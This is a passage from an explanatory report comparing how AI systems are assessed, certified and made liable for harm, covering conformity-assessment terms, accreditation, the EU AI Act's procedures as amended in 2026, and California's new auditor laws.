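# AI assurance rules compared: who certifies, what is tested, and who is liable when a system fails

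## What AI assurance, certification and liability mean

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated requirements and reporting the result so that other people can rely on it. Those people usually cannot do the checking themselves. Examples include an employer buying software that ranks job applicants, a hospital buying software that reads scans, and a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars on its streets. Countries differ on who may do the checking, what the checker must test, and who pays when a system that passed harms someone. Most of the vocabulary predates AI and comes from the rules for products such as lifts and medical devices, and from accident law.

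In this report, the "developer" is the party that makes an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name (the "provider" in EU law). The "deployer" is the party that uses the system in its own work, as the employer and the hospital do.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

The technical name for this kind of checking is conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it in its vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in, for instance, a regulation or technical standard. An assessor's finding therefore covers only the stated requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a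 coffee pot. Testing the pot against a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot show buyers that it is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory works.

The same pot can illustrate the main activities. Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, as when a laboratory switches the pot on and measures the current leaking into the casing. An inspector examines pots from a batch and decides whether the workers fitted the cords correctly, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An auditor gathers information, for example from the factory's records and staff, and works out how far the maker meets requirements fixed in advance. These activities produce evidence, and an attestation is a statement that the evidence shows the pot meets the requirements. ISO calls the maker's own attestation a declaration and an independent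 body's attestation certification. A seller's test report is therefore evidence, but not a certificate.

Outside the standards bodies, people use these words loosely. EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper from an accounting firm that sells such work, notes that policy texts sometimes treat "audit", "assurance" and "certification" as interchangeable. The "bias audit" that New York City requires for hiring software involves calculating how often a tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, which is closer to what ISO calls a test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for a continuing examination that also covers how people built and ran the system. It is safer to check what the assessor did than to rely on the label.

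An assessment can be first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on who does it. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the system, as a buyer does. A third-party assessor is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the system. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. ISO gives consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties, because they represent users. Kim and colleagues use "third party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO would call a first party.

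### The chain behind a certificate

A certificate is about as reliable as the body that issued it, and few buyers can judge that body themselves. To address this, a government usually recognises an accreditation body, which examines assessors and confirms that they are competent and impartial. An accredited assessor then checks the developer or its system. Accreditation applies to the assessor, not the AI system, so a vendor that advertises "accredited AI" is misusing the term, either by mistake or to mislead customers.

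*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which is non-profit and acts with public authority. EU law ties each accreditation to a specific activity, so a laboratory's accreditation for electrical appliances does not cover testing a model for bias. For some legally required assessments, a member state must also designate the assessor as a notified body.

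Accreditation bodies need checking too, and they evaluate one another against a standard called ISO/IEC 17011. Two international associations used to coordinate this work, one for laboratories and the other, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), mainly for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). The aim is for a result from an accredited assessor in one country to count in another, which spares companies a second round of checks. Carnahan and Phelps point out that accreditation bodies themselves attest that they comply with 17011. The chain of checks therefore ends in a self-declaration, backed by peers and usually a government.

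Accreditation is also voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification*, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves it to each certifier to decide whether to seek it. ISO's definition of certification requires only a third party, although Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, write as though only accredited bodies could certify. An unaccredited firm can therefore sell what is properly called a certificate. ISO itself issues no certificates, so no company can truthfully claim to have one from ISO.

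Accreditation bodies judge each kind of assessor against a separate standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. These standards set requirements for the assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency, but none for the AI system. The last column below follows Kuch and Kirmes, who matched the parts of an AI system to the activities that could assess them.

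| Standard | Assessor it governs | What the assessor issues | Possible use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspection report | Examining a dataset, a model or the software around it |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Certificate for an organisation | Checking how a developer or deployer manages its AI work, for example against ISO/IEC 42001 |
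| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test report | Measuring bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certificate for a product | Certifying a complete AI system, with inspections, audits and tests as evidence |

Inspection bodies are moving to a new edition of their standard, ISO/IEC 17020. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) reduced the categories of independence for these bodies from three to two. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives them three years to move from the 2012 edition, so buyers will encounter both editions during that time.

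### Checking the system and checking the organisation

Three of the standards in the table lead to a finding about a dataset, a model or a finished product, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 leads to a finding about an organisation. Sellers sometimes let one kind of finding be mistaken for the other, and the two kinds fail in different ways.

An assessor examines one version of a system under particular conditions. The developer may update it the following month, or a deployer may use it on people unlike those in the test data. Certifiers try to address this with surveillance, meaning repeat checks after they issue the certificate, but some programmes make surveillance optional. A test also covers only some of the ways a system can fail. For example, a hiring tool can pass a test for differences between men and women even if nobody has checked how it treats applicants with disabilities.

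An assessor who checks the organisation examines its quality management system, the documented procedures it uses to design, test, monitor and correct its products. The assessor can find things that a product test cannot, such as whether anyone reads the complaints, but can still miss a bad product. A company may follow its procedures and still release a tool that rejects qualified applicants, because the procedures set no limit on that kind of error.

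AI is harder to assess than a product like a coffee pot. Kuch and Kirmes argue that assessors have no agreed way to say how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or when a model counts as robust. Developers run many of their own tests, but conformity assessment needs methods that another laboratory could repeat and compare across products. Such methods are largely missing for complex models, so assessors must assess these models indirectly, through the organisation's management system and through monitoring. Kuch and Kirmes call management-system certification "the only trust anchor available" for these systems.

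Both of them work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a stake in that answer. The answer is also weaker than it sounds, because it is hard to show that well-managed companies produce better-behaved models if nobody can measure a model's behaviour in an agreed way. Kim and colleagues, whose method covers both the process and the outcomes, say they have not tried to establish that causal link. They treat each kind of evidence as incomplete without the other. But the law does not always require both. Jacobs and colleagues found that several EU product-safety procedures let a manufacturer have its product assessed with no compulsory audit of its quality management system.

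### Who pays when something goes wrong

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Suppose a coffee pot catches fire and ruins a kitchen. Under negligence, the kitchen's owner has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that careful makers run. Under strict liability for products, the owner doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but normally still has to show that the pot was defective and that the defect started the fire.

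AI systems often make that last step, causation, difficult to prove. A rejected applicant has to show that they would have got the job without the tool's error, and the employer may reply that a human recruiter would have chosen the same shortlist. When a radiologist and a program both miss a tumour, a court must decide whether an earlier warning would have changed the outcome, and then how to divide responsibility between the hospital and the developer.

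The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally lies with the injured person and is hard to meet when the developer holds the logs, training data and test results. A legislature that wants to help claimants can require companies to disclose these records, or presume that a company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. In practice, the burden of proof and access to evidence may matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

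ISO states that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A certificate may help a developer argue that it took reasonable care, but it blocks a legal claim only where the law says so. One example is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it has met a stated condition, such as passing an audit.

A regulator's fine punishes a company for breaking the rules and warns other companies, but the money ordinarily goes to the state, not to the person harmed. A regulator can fine a company for missing paperwork even if nobody was hurt. Following every rule doesn't necessarily protect a company from owing damages. Some regulators have a separate power to order refunds or other redress. Where they don't, the injured person needs a settlement, an insurance payment or a successful court claim to be compensated.

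### Four basic designs

Under self-declaration, the developer checks its own system and states that it complies. This is the cheapest design for everyone except, possibly, the person harmed. It relies on the developer being competent and honest, and on someone being ready to catch the cases where it isn't. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit products where non-compliance would do little damage, where penalties are adequate, or where the authorities can get bad products off the market. The last condition is less reassuring for AI, because although a developer can withdraw software in an afternoon, this does nothing for applicants the software has already rejected, who may never learn why.

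Under a system of private accredited assessors, the developer needs a certificate or report from an outside body. How well the system works depends on the chain described above, on standards that cover the right hazards, and on having enough qualified assessors. The developer usually pays the assessor's fee, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to please the developer.

A state can also do the reviewing itself, as the US Department of Agriculture does when it inspects meat and poultry. Officials do not depend on the developer for their next contract, but they need a budget, staff who understand the technology and legal power to see inside the system. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise agencies to ask whether they really need to do such work internally and have the resources to keep doing it.

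The remaining design is liability after the event, which lets the developer sell first and leaves the courts to deal with the harm. It needs no assessor, but it relies on injured people discovering what happened to them, affording a lawyer and proving their case, and on a defendant with the money to pay. It makes systems safer in advance only if developers expect all that to happen. Carnahan and Phelps ask agencies, among other questions, whether there is evidence that product liability deters.

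Real regimes mix these designs. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission combines compulsory third-party testing with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls. Carnahan and Phelps say that choosing a mixture means weighing the severity and likely frequency of harm against the cost of proving compliance, and they call the result an estimate, since nobody can calculate it. They also tell agencies to ask whether science-based methods for determining conformity exist. For much of AI, such methods are still only partly available, and replacing a private assessor with a state reviewer does not change that.

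Anyone trying to understand a particular regime can start with five questions:

- Which systems does it cover, and who decides whether a given system falls inside?
- Who assesses them: the developer, an accredited private body, an official, or nobody until something goes wrong?
- What do the assessors test: the system, the organisation or both, and against which written requirements?
- Who pays for the assessment, and can that party choose or replace the assessor?
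- Who pays for harm, and what must the injured person prove first?

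## The European Union: self-assessment, notified bodies and the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires little or nothing for most others. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment before a developer may sell them or put them into service in the EU. The developer usually does this assessment itself. An outside assessor is involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or when it works on biometric data such as faces.

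The EU changed these rules before most of them took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. It also changed how developers classify and assess their systems. Guides written before that summer are likely to be wrong about dates, procedures or both.

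### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the job it does.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex lists 11 laws, on toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods, and high-risk AI in these products has to meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. For these products, the Act's requirements apply only through changes to those laws, so a carmaker does not take a driverless car through an AI Act assessment.

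The Omnibus also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not qualify. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on someone has a safety purpose. Software that sends lifts to busy floors is meant to save time and would normally fall outside the definition, but Article 6(1b) includes it if a malfunction would endanger passengers. A developer therefore can't avoid the definition just by describing its product as a convenience, although it is still the first to judge what a malfunction could do.

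Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) allows this exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, spot patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. Software that converts CVs into a common format could be exempt, but software that scores the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

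The developer decides whether this exemption applies. It must record its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that requests them, but it does not need prior approval. The Omnibus makes outside scrutiny a little harder because developers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in the database.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

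An organisation that intended only to use AI can legally become a "provider". Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably changed its purpose in this way. The employer must then carry out a conformity assessment and produce technical documentation for a system whose training it knows little about.

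The original developer must help, which under the Omnibus includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A developer that refuses now risks a fine. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this restriction in its terms of use, leaving the employer responsible for an assessment it has little chance of completing properly.

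### The dates

The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). So in late 2026, no developer yet needs an AI Act conformity assessment to sell a high-risk system.

The rules also exempt systems that developers lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, placing one unit on the market is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without an assessment. Few software products stay the same for long, so this protection may end quickly, but it gives developers a reason to describe their updates as minor. Developers and deployers of systems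 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who performs the assessment. The Act has two procedures of its own: internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). Both cover the organisation as well as the system.

| Step | Annex VI: internal control | Annex VII: notified body |
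|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The developer checks its own system against Article 17 | The notified body examines it and approves or rejects it |
| Technical documentation | The developer checks that the file shows compliance | The notified body examines the file, with access to training, validation and test data where necessary |
| Testing | The developer relies on its own tests | The notified body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the developer's do not satisfy it |
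| Access to the trained model | No outsider sees it | The notified body can obtain it after exhausting other reasonable means |
| Design process and monitoring plan | The developer checks that both match the documentation | The notified body covers both when it examines and audits the quality management system |
| Result | The developer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking | The notified body issues a certificate, after which the developer signs the declaration and adds the CE marking |
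| Later checks | The developer monitors the system itself | The notified body audits periodically, may test again and reviews planned changes |

The CE marking looks similar under both procedures, but the evidence behind it differs. Under Annex VII, the notified body's number appears with the marking, so a buyer can tell that an outside body took part and look it up. Under Annex VI, the internal control procedure, a company can use the marking without anyone outside it reviewing the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control requires only one check of the quality management system, whereas a notified body audits it repeatedly.

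Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, so developers of hiring tools, exam-scoring software and credit-scoring systems ordinarily don't deal with a notified body. Legislators reasoned that certifiers had experience of product safety and that these systems posed different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend the notified-body assessment in Annex VII to these seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

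Biometric systems are the exception, including those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Their developers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. If the police or an immigration or asylum authority will use the system, a market surveillance authority, the public body that monitors products already on sale, acts as the notified body.

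The choice therefore depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The two bodies published the first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026.

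The quality management standard will not allow biometric developers to assess their own systems. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal cites it, and only for the requirements it covers. This one covers quality management under Article 17, but the choice between self-assessment and outside assessment under Article 43 depends on standards for the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Unless those standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, every developer of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

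### What the developer has to test and document

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that either kind of assessor must check.

| Article | What the developer tests or examines | What it documents or builds in |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, including from misuse; performance against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand | A risk management process that continues for the system's whole life |
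| 10. Data | Whether the data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible; likely biases | The origin of the data, how staff prepared them, and any gaps |
| 11. Technical documentation | The test results that go into the file | A file on the design, data, testing and performance, complete before sale |
| 12. Records | Whether the system logs relevant events | Automatic logging |
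| 13. Information for deployers | Whether deployers can interpret the output | Instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14. Human oversight | Whether a person can understand, override and stop the system | Controls and guidance for that person |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance, and resistance to errors and attacks such as poisoned training data | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions |

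None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 lets developers choose their own thresholds as long as they do so before testing. Two companies could test equally biased hiring tools and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different thresholds. Harmonised standards may narrow this freedom. But Kuch and Kirmes argue that laboratories have no agreed measure of acceptable bias, and if that is right, the people drafting the standards face the same problem.

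The Omnibus makes it easier to test for bias. A developer can't measure bias against an ethnic group without knowing which people belong to it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a lets developers and deployers process this information to find and correct bias, if other data would not work and they delete it afterwards. Small and medium-sized companies may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept this form.

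### AI inside regulated products

For AI in Section A products, Article 43(3) requires the developer to follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues built a table matching every product category in Section A, as it stood before the Omnibus, to the procedures open to its manufacturer. Most of the product laws draw on a common EU set of eight basic modules, lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. In module B a notified body examines a specimen or design, in module G it examines a single finished item, and in module H it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality management system.

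All eight modules appeared in the table. The variant closest to Annex VII, which combines approval of the quality management system with examination of the design, was available only for lifts and cableways. The authors, who all work for the German accreditation body, base three main criticisms on this.

They object that the Act borrows its idea of high risk from product law. Most of the product laws predate the Act, and legislators decided which goods needed an outside assessor without considering what AI might do in them. If a manufacturer adds an AI safety component to a product that has never needed such an assessor, Article 6(1) does not classify the AI as high-risk, even if it makes the product more dangerous. The Omnibus kept that structure and narrowed the category by excluding products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

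Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in these products is still high-risk, although a literal reading would exclude it because the laws do not "require" an outside assessment. Their reason is that Article 43(3) contains a rule for such cases that would otherwise be pointless. The amended article supports their reading. It preserves the manufacturer's choice of procedure even where the product includes high-risk AI, which makes sense only if such products can include high-risk AI.

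A second criticism concerns custom-made medical devices. EU law exempts them from assessment by a notified body, apart from implants in the highest risk class. AI in the exempt devices is therefore not high-risk under the Act, so none of the requirements for high-risk systems apply. The authors' example is custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. They think legislators overlooked the problem, and the Omnibus does not fix it. The gap may be small for now, since manufacturers make custom-made devices to a prescription for a particular patient, and most medical software serves many patients. It could grow if developers begin to build software for individuals.

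The remaining criticism is that some procedures let an assessor check only the AI system or only the manufacturer's quality management system. The original Article 43(3) required the notified body to examine the AI system's technical documentation, but to audit the quality management system only if the product law required it. Critics consider this inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because a single examination can't show how the company will respond when the system's behaviour changes. In its draft of the Omnibus, the Commission proposed adding the audit but dropping the examination of the system, so a manufacturer under module H could have passed on its quality management alone.

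Legislators required both in the final version. Article 43(3) applies the parts of Annex VII on approving and monitoring the quality management system, and those on documentation, tests and access to the trained model. This answers the criticism wherever a notified body carries out the assessment.

A manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment may keep using it if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The article requires an assessment of the quality management system in every case, but the parts of Annex VII it refers to are written for cases involving a notified body, and it is unclear how they work without one. The Commission must still decide, by 2 August 2027, where equivalent rules in product law can replace parts of the Act, including Article 17 on quality management.

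Machinery is no longer covered by this arrangement. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must take effect by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules on quality management. But assessment will follow the Machinery Regulation's own procedures, which for some machinery include one that examines the design without requiring an audit of the organisation. Industrial robots could therefore still have the problem that legislators solved for lifts and medical devices.

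### Who becomes a notified body

A certifier that wants to assess high-risk AI applies to the notifying authority in its member state. It must show that it is independent of the developers it assesses, does not sell them consulting, carries liability insurance and has enough staff who understand the relevant kind of AI. Accreditation is the usual evidence, though a certifier may submit other documents. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months otherwise.

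A notified body's designation covers only certain kinds of system, which are described by codes the Omnibus introduced. One group of codes identifies the product law, another the type of biometric system, and a third the technology, such as image processing, generative AI or agents. A body with the code for emotion recognition but not the one for generative AI should not assess an emotion-recognition system built on a language model. Buyers and developers can look up a body's codes before relying on its certificate.

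Many likely candidates for notified body status already assess medical devices, lifts or radio equipment under other laws. Where the product law allows it, they can seek designation under both that law and the AI Act through a single application and assessment. A body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers them all. Member states can also reuse their existing authorities. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, already handles notifications for radio equipment and does the same for AI in that equipment.

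Existing notified bodies may assess AI in the products they cover before receiving a new designation, provided their current authority has checked their independence, competence and staffing against the Act's requirements. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it in January 2028, half a year before the rules for these products start in August. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. A body still waiting for a decision in August 2028 would have the better argument for continuing, because only the article is binding, but a developer choosing that body has good reason to ask how far its application has got.

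Notified bodies may also lack capacity. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all their clients' medical AI. Team-NB's members would benefit from a lighter procedure, and the temporary power eases the problem, but the association's concern about timing is hard to dispute.

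The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body. Neither accreditation makes the company a notified body, which requires designation by a member state. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the designated bodies, and a developer should check it before signing a contract.

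### The AI Office's own role

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for AI, supervises some systems in place of national authorities. These are systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first category include AI in Annex I products or critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

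Under Article 75(1e), the Office must also assess these systems before sale if they are high-risk and need a third-party assessment. Since the exceptions remove nearly all regulated products, this requirement mainly covers biometric systems. If a chatbot company adds emotion recognition to an assistant built on its own model, and has no complete set of standards to follow, it applies to the Commission for the assessment. If the same company sells a hiring tool built on that model, the Office supervises the tool, but the company still assesses it itself under Annex VI.

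The Commission must entrust the tests to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and it can withdraw the work immediately if that body performs badly. The developer pays the notified body directly. Under Annex VII, a developer ordinarily chooses its assessor as well as paying it, but here the Commission controls who gets the work, so an assessor has less to gain from pleasing the developer.

### Keeping an approval valid

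A notified body's certificate lasts for up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in an Annex I product. The body can renew it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same period. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem in time. A self-assessment under Annex VI produces no certificate and stands until the developer changes the system or an authority challenges the assessment.

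Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition. It covers a change to the intended purpose, or a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. If the developer of a system that keeps learning describes the expected changes in advance and has them assessed, those changes do not trigger a new assessment. Retraining a hiring tool each month on new data could qualify as an expected change, but extending the tool to decisions about dismissal would not.

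Developers must also run a post-market monitoring system to collect information on how their products perform in use and check that they still comply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Deployers watch how the AI system operates and report problems to the developer. For self-assessed systems, this monitoring may be the only routine check after release, and it again relies on the developer to look for its own mistakes.

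Developers must report serious incidents, normally to the national market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. They have 15 days from learning of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that illegally discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident even if nobody is physically injured. But discrimination is much harder to notice than a death, and the deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of it.

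Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference copy of the amended law, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Notified bodies can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on their independence, competence or conduct.

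For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders, and recover the full cost of its investigation if it finds a breach. The fines and daily penalties go into the EU budget. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE marking does not protect the developer from a separate product liability claim.

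## The United States: registered auditors, verification organisations and federal agencies

Congress has passed no general AI safety law comparable to the EU's AI Act, so the United States has no general federal certificate for AI systems and no equivalent of the CE marking. The kind of product a system is part of and, increasingly, state law determine whether anyone outside the company checks it before sale. A vendor that advertises "federally certified AI" is at best describing approval of something narrower, such as a medical device.

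### What federal agencies do

Congress gives federal agencies powers over particular products and industries, and an agency can demand an assessment only where a statute allows it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain AI, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles, including driverless ones. No agency has a similar power over hiring software. Laws against discrimination and deceptive selling still apply to the companies that sell or use it, but usually only after it is in use.

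For everything else, the federal government mainly offers guidance. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A company that says it "follows NIST" is therefore making a first-party declaration. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but its work with developers is also voluntary and does not lead to a certificate.

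*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, says state legislators are using NIST's work as a baseline for binding rules. Four states passed laws on outside assessment in 2026, but only Illinois requires any developer to be assessed. California requires certain auditors to register but does not require developers to hire them, Connecticut set up a voluntary pilot, and Virginia ordered a study.

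### California's verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that the state recognises as having the expertise to assess AI risks. The legislative tracker GovBuddy provides the law's full text on its page *SB 813* (2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency decides who becomes an IVO. By 1 January 2028, it must work out how auditors apply, which criteria they have to meet and when it will suspend or remove them. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO, so the rules could be in place in 2028 before any IVO has been approved.

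An applicant must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer the market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to approve a bad system, although it does not stop a disappointed developer from hiring a different IVO the following year.

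SB 813 resembles accreditation because the state judges the assessor, not the AI system. But an accreditation body works from an international standard, and under SB 813 the agency writes its own criteria. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but they will also be advising on the rules for people who may later assess their employers.

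The law is less clear about what an IVO assesses. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts "covered" audits for others. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That seems to describe a check on the organisation, but the criteria for IVOs concern the risks of an AI system or model. Under another clause, an IVO need not conduct audits of legal compliance to register. A laboratory that only tests models might therefore qualify, or it might not meet the definition of an auditor. The agency will probably have to settle this in its criteria.

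Earlier drafts were more ambitious. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a mid-2026 version that would have created a commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI, a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted law has no commission. It mentions the "identification of standards", but the agency's specific duties concern who may be an IVO, not how safe a system must be.

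Taking part is voluntary for developers and deployers. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, selling or using AI in California, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "California's new audit requirements". The public may not learn how a system performed, because each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding, but not on the systems it assessed.

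### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a wider group than the IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page from the news organisation's legislative database, an auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
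- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The agency registers auditors without examining them, so a registration number alone is no evidence of skill. The agency publishes what each auditor submits, issues a registration number that must appear in the auditor's advertising, and states that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers can use the register to compare auditors and to check whether one is working unregistered, which is illegal.

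Registered auditors must have competent staff and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Their reports must give the scope and results of the audit, explain, where appropriate, how the company could fix each deficiency, and disclose what the auditor could not examine. This disclosure may be the most useful part for a reader, since an auditor who never saw the training data must say so. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for ten years.

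The independence rules bar an auditor from checking a system or process that it materially helped to design or run. The auditor also cannot assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The rule on auditors going to work for the audited company is weaker, because it prohibits seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

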